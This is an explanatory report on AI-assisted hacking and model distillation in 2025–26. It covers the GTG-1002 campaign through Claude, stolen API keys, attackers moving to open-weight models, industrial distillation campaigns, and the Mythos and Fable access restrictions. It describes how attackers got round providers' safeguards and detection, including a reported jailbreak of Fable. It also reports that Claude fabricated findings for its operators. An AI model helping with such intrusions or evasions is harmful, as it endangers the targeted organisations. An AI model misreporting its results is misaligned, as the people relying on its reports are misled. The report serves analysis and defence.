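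The attack's persistence eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published this as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.) In the ten days after detection, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its report doesn't date the group's first request, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took, but several break-ins had already happened by then.

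### Skilled labour limits the number of targets

Breaking into a well-defended organisation takes skilled people, and even a government has a limited number of them, which limits how many targets it can attack at once. Rented instances loosen this limit because the attacker can hand them part of the work without hiring anyone.

Suppose a group has five operators who each work 40 hours a week, and a target takes 100 hours of skilled work. These numbers are invented. The number of targets the group can handle each week is

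operators × hours per week ÷ (hours per target × (1 − share delegated)).

| Work delegated to the model | Operator hours per target | Targets per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 90%, with 10 hours spent checking the results | 20 | 10 |

Once the group has enough instances to do the delegated work, adding more only produces more results awaiting approval. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. If each run takes four hours and each review ten minutes, one operator can keep about 25 runs going, and results from any further runs have to wait.

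GTG-1002 ran into the problem in the last row of the table. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which used up their scarce hours. A more reliable model could be worth more to such a group than any number of extra copies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) argues more generally that AI that makes errors needs human review, while a reliable system could scale far beyond what people can supervise.

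The table also omits the time needed to build the controlling software. If that took 1,000 hours and the group attacked only 30 targets, it would add about 33 hours per target and cancel much of the saving, but over 300 targets it would add only about 3 hours per target.

More attempts also mean more break-ins, unless defenders make each attempt less likely to succeed. But Lohn points out that each attempt gives someone another chance to discover and trace the attackers. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because of the same high volume of work that made Claude useful to the group.

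### What outside researchers doubted

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like Anthropic's: traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not tell whether they were victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

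Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations, but everyone else has to take Anthropic's word for what happened.

Other critics doubted that the campaign was new. The security consultant Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do what nobody else could. Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable.

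Anthropic agrees about the tools. According to its report, the group used mostly standard open-source programs, and the novelty was in how it combined them. Claude also fabricated results, so the attackers didn't get everything they wanted either, which partly answers Tentler. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would have had little reason to mention the fabrications, although the report also recommends AI for defence, which Anthropic sells.

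Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, raised a more damaging objection. She noted that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks the AI sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done. A conventional scanner can also run overnight without a person. If such tools would have saved 50 of the 100 hours in the example anyway, delegating 90% of the work to Claude makes the group five times as productive instead of ten. Klein estimates that the work would have taken a team of about ten, but Anthropic has published too little for anyone to check this.

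Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own. She suspected that they wanted Washington to see them. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the alternatives. Other groups with apparent state links kept using it after the case became public, when such a message to Washington would no longer have been new.

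### What hosting gave each side

GTG-1002 needed only accounts to use a leading model, and did not have to train one, buy the chips to run it or steal its weights.

Anthropic could read the group's requests, so it knew which organisations to warn and which accounts to close. OpenAI could likewise read the requests of the hackers it caught using GPT-4.

Closing the accounts didn't remove the intruders from the networks they had entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. Anthropic's warning to the victims therefore mattered as much as the ban, because only they could lock the intruders out.

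*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude for preparation such as writing malware, and 54 had used it to help them move around inside a network they had breached. In a more detailed analysis, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now stand out by how they coordinate the model's work rather than by their technical skill. The study includes only people Anthropic caught, so it can't show what share of attackers avoid detection.

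### Why providers may still fail to control access

Lohn doubts that a host's controls will always work, because the number of users and requests may be too large.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and attackers run 1,000 of them. If its software flags 90% of the attackers and one honest customer in 1,000, it will flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers. At two hours per investigation, checking them all would take eleven people a full year. Many of the flagged honest customers would be security professionals, who test their clients' defences using much the same methods as criminals.

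Lohn's other reason is that a rejected customer can go to a less scrupulous provider, perhaps in a hostile country. He thinks rival providers might still agree on some limits, since even hostile governments may want to keep terrorists from using their models. An agreement against espionage seems much less likely, because the governments that would have to enforce it spy too.

Attackers can also use stolen accounts. A customer's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string the provider uses to determine whom to bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only other customers' keys. Know-your-customer checks can't prevent this because they verify only the key's owner, so the provider has to notice when a familiar account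 behaves unusually. Even a large price increase would not deter a thief, who pays nothing for the model's work.

### Similar campaigns in 2026

The activist was one of several attackers whom Anthropic caught between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Group | Who Anthropic thinks it was | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached |
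| GTG-20006 | Operators linked to Russian state espionage | More than 20 targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data from about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached |

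One person with stolen keys thus attacked more organisations than the state-sponsored group had in 2025, which fits the argument about labour. He wasn't necessarily the better hacker, since a political party's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company. Anthropic also found that some groups had downloaded publicly available software for coordinating attacks, which let them avoid much of the work that Klein had called the hardest part for GTG-1002.

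Cheaper labour also puts less valuable targets at risk. If skilled labour costs $50 an hour, an attack that takes 100 hours costs $5,000, so attacking a business for data worth $2,000 would lose money. If the operators need only ten hours, the attack costs $500 plus the price of the tokens, and the same business becomes worth attacking.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so the share of work the model did is a poor guide to the harm. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

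### Attackers who use open-weight models

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who did what Lohn expected of rejected customers and ran attacks with DeepSeek, a model whose developer publishes its weights. The hacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but used neither for attacks, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests, and the company disabled a linked account. Forkast reports that OpenAI did this before Unit 42 had shared any intelligence.

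DeepSeek looked for targets and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. Outside investigators learned so much only because the agent accidentally made its own files public, whereas OpenAI could act on its records as soon as it recognised the misuse.

The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found the same preference among other Chinese hackers. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports the firm's finding that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. By the formula above, a team of fixed size would double its targets by delegating half its work, though these groups may also have hired more people. TeamT5's chief analyst said hackers want Western models but find their safeguards harder to get around. The firm had seen no attacks using Kimi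 K3, a stronger Chinese model, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

Other open-weight models may soon make the choice easier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. Lawfare describes an intrusion in which someone with little apparent expertise used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that the same person could now do it with Qwen 3.6 on a private computer.

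If Lawfare is right, a ban delays an attacker with easy targets for little longer than it takes to switch models. It is a bigger setback for someone who wants to break into a well-defended company, because the best open-weight models were still several months behind in AISI's hacking tests.

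## The distillation of Claude and other American models

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, perhaps partly because their developers train them on the hosted models' answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to answer the same way. The developer never obtains the teacher's weights, so protecting the weights from theft doesn't prevent distillation.

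Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute in 2026 was about Chinese companies that, according to Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government, distilled American models without permission.

### How a student learns from a teacher's text

Suppose the teacher answers a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

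Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the question and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 5%, its logarithm is −3.0. If training raises the probability to 50%, the logarithm rises to −0.7. Developers use the same objective when they train a model on ordinary text, so distillation needs no special equipment.

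The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The examples were too few to teach a model to read and write, which Qwen could already do, but they could teach it to work through problems more like o1.

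The method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in 2015 gives the student much more information. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, so for a language model the objective becomes

Σₜ Σᵥ q(*v*) log p(*v*),

where q(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t*, and p(*v*) is the student's. Say the teacher is completing "The contract is" and gives "void" 60%, "voidable" 30% and "valid" 10%. Hinton's student learns all three numbers at once. A customer who buys text sees one word. Even after asking 100 times, the customer's estimate for "voidable" would typically be off by four or five percentage points, and the same problem arises at every later word.

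In one of Hinton's experiments, the student model learned to read handwritten digits but was trained on no images of a 3. After the researchers corrected its bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the test 3s, because the teacher model's probabilities for images of other digits had indicated which of those images looked a little like a 3. Text alone carries far less of this information.

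Longer answers partly make up for the loss. A student model learns almost nothing about solving mathematics problems from the reply "42", but if the teacher also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, each token provides some training signal about how to solve them. This makes a model's reasoning its most valuable output to a competitor, which is one reason providers hide or summarise it.

A teacher model can also grade a student's several attempts at a problem, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it could in principle make the student better than its teacher at problems where grading is easier than solving.

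### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

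Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 to Alibaba's AI laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

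The American government made its own accusation on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development.

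The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but not of results. They also include GPT-5 among twelve models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not resolve the conflict with their own dates.

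Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published much larger numbers in a report that named seven companies. It gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
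| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The 151 million overlap with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes MiniMax collected such conversations itself by reselling access to American models through a shell company.

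Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected rather than to create new training examples. Alibaba also had Claude help with research on the design of Alibaba's own models.

Anthropic found that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as output from its Kimi model. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers, including one who was working with data from a Russian government agency. The customers had chosen a Chinese model, but their data, including working passwords, went to an American company. Customers who see only the answers can't tell which system produced them, as was also the case with the misrouted requests of 2025.

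On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts, beginning in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, with peaks on July 24 and 25. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI didn't claim that the attempts had succeeded.

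Outside researchers have confirmed part of OpenAI's account. In early July, they recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their attack stopped working after they reported the weakness. Their work shows that the extraction was possible but does not identify who else did it.

On November 17, Reuters published the best evidence from outside the American companies, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The Straits Times cites a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that distilling American models is common in Chinese industry and that researchers often do it openly, but they can't confirm Anthropic's counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, warns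 that the figures it takes from Anthropic are allegations that no one has independently verified.

### What 151 million answers would cost

Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, including the reasoning. That is 302 billion tokens. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable as $50 per million output tokens, so the bill would be

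151 million × 2,000 × $50 ÷ 1 million = $15.1 million.

Alibaba mostly used Opus models rather than Fable. If they cost half as much, the bill falls to about $7.6 million.

The questions cost extra, especially for programming agents. At 25 input tokens for every output token, each exchange would involve 50,000 input tokens. At $10 per million, OpenAI's input price for Astra, that would add about $75 million. If nearly all of the input were cached and cost a tenth as much, it would add about $8 million.

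If we also assume that training a frontier model costs $1 billion, the answers alone cost 1.5% of that, and the total with uncached input is about 9%. Either is a small price for a shortcut to abilities that took a competitor years to develop.

The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the buyer still has to train a student model. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, about fifty times as much as Alibaba's answers in this example. A developer needs the chips and text for that first stage whether or not it distils later. Distillation saves much of the later work, such as paying experts to write good examples and running experiments to find which training works.

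The American agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at $50 per million tokens, even 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000, which would raise the figure by less than a tenth. The figure also leaves out a larger expense, the money American developers spent building the models that produced the data.

Distillation is the practical form of Bostrom and Shulman's worry about copies that sell the valuable knowledge they contain. A provider that can't tell competitors from ordinary customers has to charge both a price that ordinary customers will pay, even though an answer is worth far more to a competitor that can train on it.

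### How much of the teacher crosses over

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, as The Straits Times reports. A smaller student model can store less of the teacher's knowledge, and it learns only from the questions its developer thinks to ask.

Models trained to imitate others can also seem more capable than they are. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the results were impressed, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

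Copying reasoning works much better. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. Since 1,000 examples can hardly contain much new mathematics, the Qwen model must already have had most of the ability it needed. The same examples would do far less for a weak model, and competition mathematics is easier to train for than many kinds of office work.

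Anthropic says its own research found that distillation substantially improves a student's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student, and that the student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. This is plausible if distillation transfers general reasoning. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it has an interest in a finding that supports its case for export controls.

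Public test scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering, as SCSP acknowledges. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index shows the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. The gap had grown to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163.

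The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that distillation explains most of the progress. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when the gap had already shrunk a great deal. The gap then grew during 2025, while the campaigns continued. In Epoch AI's measurements, open-weight models also didn't get closer to the frontier in 2026, although the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September. Distillation may still have kept the lag from growing, and the count may have risen partly because Anthropic got better at detecting distillation.

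Distillation also involves a delay. A developer can't query a model until it has access to it, and then needs time to collect the answers, train the student and test it. So distillation could explain why a follower stays a few months behind instead of a few years, but copying answers alone wouldn't put it ahead.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

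A delay at Z.ai offers some evidence of what happens when distillation gets harder. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but was delayed partly by better American safeguards, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On November 23, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says can match models three or four times as large. If the source and Z.ai are both right, Z.ai needed answers from American models to keep to its schedule but could still make progress with fewer of them. New American limits on rented chips could delay GLM-5.5 further, which would make the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate.

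### Terms of use, theft and sanctions

Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using the output to build competing models. A provider could claim breach of contract, but the customer may have signed up under a false name from a country where the provider doesn't do business. Anthropic says some of the account sellers used stolen credit cards, which is a crime regardless of how the output is used.

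American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about Anthropic's appeal for government help in June. The US government has instead argued that some of it amounts to theft of intellectual property. Commerce Department officials raised this with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

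That month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose covert distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He didn't explain where that line was. Besides sanctions, he mentioned the Entity List, a blacklist of companies to which American firms can't ship goods, software or technology without a licence.

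The threat lost some force because the government had already hesitated to use the list. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). By mid-October 2026, the government still hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Listing one would do little to stop it from getting Claude's answers, since Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies. A listing would hurt the developer mainly by cutting off its access to other American products.

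In China, critics see the accusations as an attempt to protect a monopoly. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. He said, correctly, that the whole industry uses distillation, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation.

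Chinese developers seem less sure of their position than Tian. Some have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins, according to Reuters' source. The answer matters to academics too. The Shanghai researchers published what they did with 5,000 answers, and a rule strict enough to forbid that work would also forbid a good deal of ordinary research.

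### What providers can do about it

A single distillation request can look harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which an honest customer might well do. Distillation becomes apparent when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at one skill that would be valuable for training. Anthropic uses software to look for such patterns, shares what it finds with other companies, and requires customers who seem suspicious to prove their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, so that collected transcripts are less useful for training another model.

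OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described similar defences in July. According to Semafor, the company uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who try to extract reasoning or produce large amounts of training data. OpenAI says it fully disrupted that month's campaign by July 28. It still had to bring partner-hosted copies of its models up to the same standard, because attackers can use whichever seller protects a model least.

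The American agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could spoil the training of the copied model without alerting its developer. But a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, and a law firm that received slightly worse contract summaries might not notice for months. Refusing the request does less damage, because an honest customer can see the refusal and complain.

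Distillers blocked by one company's defences can also turn to another company's models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. The safeguards that stopped Z.ai were specific to hacking and may not have protected Fable's other abilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable to train Kimi K3, whose origins Moonshot defends.

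Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access to a model may be the most reliable defence against distillation, but the developer then loses most of the customers who would pay for it.

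## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic gave up most of those customers in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It was worried about hacking rather than distillation. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic decided by itself who could use the model. By the end of June, the US government had barred foreigners from two newer Anthropic models, and OpenAI was releasing its newest model only to customers the government had approved.

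### Anthropic chooses the first users

Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source programs.

Some of the flaws were very old. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone undetected for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

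Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic hoped to sell similar models more widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

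This was structured access, controlled mainly by choosing who could be a customer. The choice also affected competition, because two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services. A competitor without access couldn't offer its clients the same search for flaws.

### When a head start helps

A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. The argument for letting defenders use it first is that the flaws they repair will stay repaired when attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic calls this giving defenders "a head start".

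The head start has to be long enough for someone to find the flaw, for the software's maintainer to write and test a fix, and for users to install it. Suppose finding and fixing take *F* weeks, and the number of machines without the fix then halves every *H* weeks. If attackers catch up after *T* weeks, and *T* is longer than *F*, the share of machines still exposed is

2^(−(*T* − *F*)/*H*).

The six weeks for finding and fixing in the table is an assumption. The other software figures are also invented, but 17 and 30 weeks correspond to the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the best models in 2026.

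| Software | Unfixed machines halve every | Exposed if attackers catch up after 9 weeks | After 17 weeks | After 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | week | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Office server | 4 weeks | 59% | 15% | 2% |
| Hospital equipment | year | 96% | 86% | 73% |

The extra months help office servers most. A hospital would gain more from disconnecting its old machines from the internet.

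A published fix can increase the risk to people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anthropic kept the details of unfixed flaws secret and published only a cryptographic hash of them, a kind of fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew. The secrecy protects users until the fix comes out, but it doesn't protect those who install the fix late.

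Repair work can also take longer than the search. If a model finds 4,000 flaws and maintainers can fix 100 a week, the repairs will take 40 weeks, and attackers may have caught up by then. The model can help write fixes, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to check that the fixes don't break anything. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, or $1 for every $25 of free usage.

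No single developer controls how long the head start lasts. On June 26, 11 weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol had safeguards, so this result didn't mean that attackers had caught up. But if open-weight models lag by the usual amount, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

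Organisations without access to the model still benefit from the work of those that have it. A small bank, for example, gets Microsoft's and Apple's fixes. But it remains exposed where it depends on software that no participant examines, such as a program written by its own staff or a small supplier.

Admitting more defenders would help with this, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal, which is the best security argument for a short list. If each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing control of its account, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 customers and 87% with 200. Close monitoring can make a longer list safer by limiting what a thief does with a stolen account.

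### The June executive order

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2. It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and to work with the government to select those partners.

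An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Both versions ruled out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

The Associated Press described the government's 30-day head start as a period before public release, in a story AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), but the order puts those 30 days before release to trusted partners. It sets no minimum for how long those partners then have the model for defensive work before everyone else gets it.

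The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A large technology company drawing up an invitation list could easily miss organisations like these.

Agencies had 60 days to set up the framework. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about a week after Trump signed the order, so the framework didn't exist yet.

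### The directive of June 12

Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's most advanced model. Its safeguards redirected certain questions, including some about hacking and biology, to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the version for selected users, did not have those extra safeguards.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including access by its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

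The government hadn't told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably screen users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press explains. Suppose a law firm has an account for 200 lawyers, three of whom are in the country on work visas. Anthropic knows who pays the bill but not who types each question. If the firm has built a service on Claude for its own clients, Anthropic may know nothing about those clients. Know-your-customer checks on the firm wouldn't reveal the nationality of each user, and Anthropic would have had to check every user that same evening.

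Admitting a few approved customers is much easier than finding every foreigner among the users of a public service. A ban on foreigners therefore tends to become a list of permitted customers, and Mythos 5 returned two weeks later only for approved customers.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

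### Can an answer be an export?

Customers of a hosted model receive text but not the weights, so it is doubtful whether using the model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. One of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter applied to everyone who isn't an American citizen or lawful resident, including people with no connection to those countries or to intelligence work. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

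For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to a French colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to France. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Previous practice suggests that using a hosted model isn't one:

- In a 2014 opinion, Commerce found no export of software when people use it in the cloud without downloading it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.
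- In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.
- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

Commerce could argue that access is equivalent to release because customers can distill the model. The Harvard essay argues that sharing object code doesn't count as releasing source code just because someone could reconstruct the source from it. Distillation is probably a stronger argument than this comparison suggests, because companies appear to do it on an industrial scale. But it would justify limits on customers who send millions of requests, not a ban on a single visitor asking Fable to check a spreadsheet.

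The government's case was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing the technology.

The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". On June 18, members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce to explain it, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing in part that Fable's output is informational material, which some American sanctions law protects from restriction.

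### Was Fable dangerous?

The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Amazon believed the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

If that was right, officials had a good reason to act quickly. In the example above, 59% of office servers would still have been exposed when Fable came out, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. Anyone with an account could have searched those servers for flaws that defenders hadn't yet fixed.

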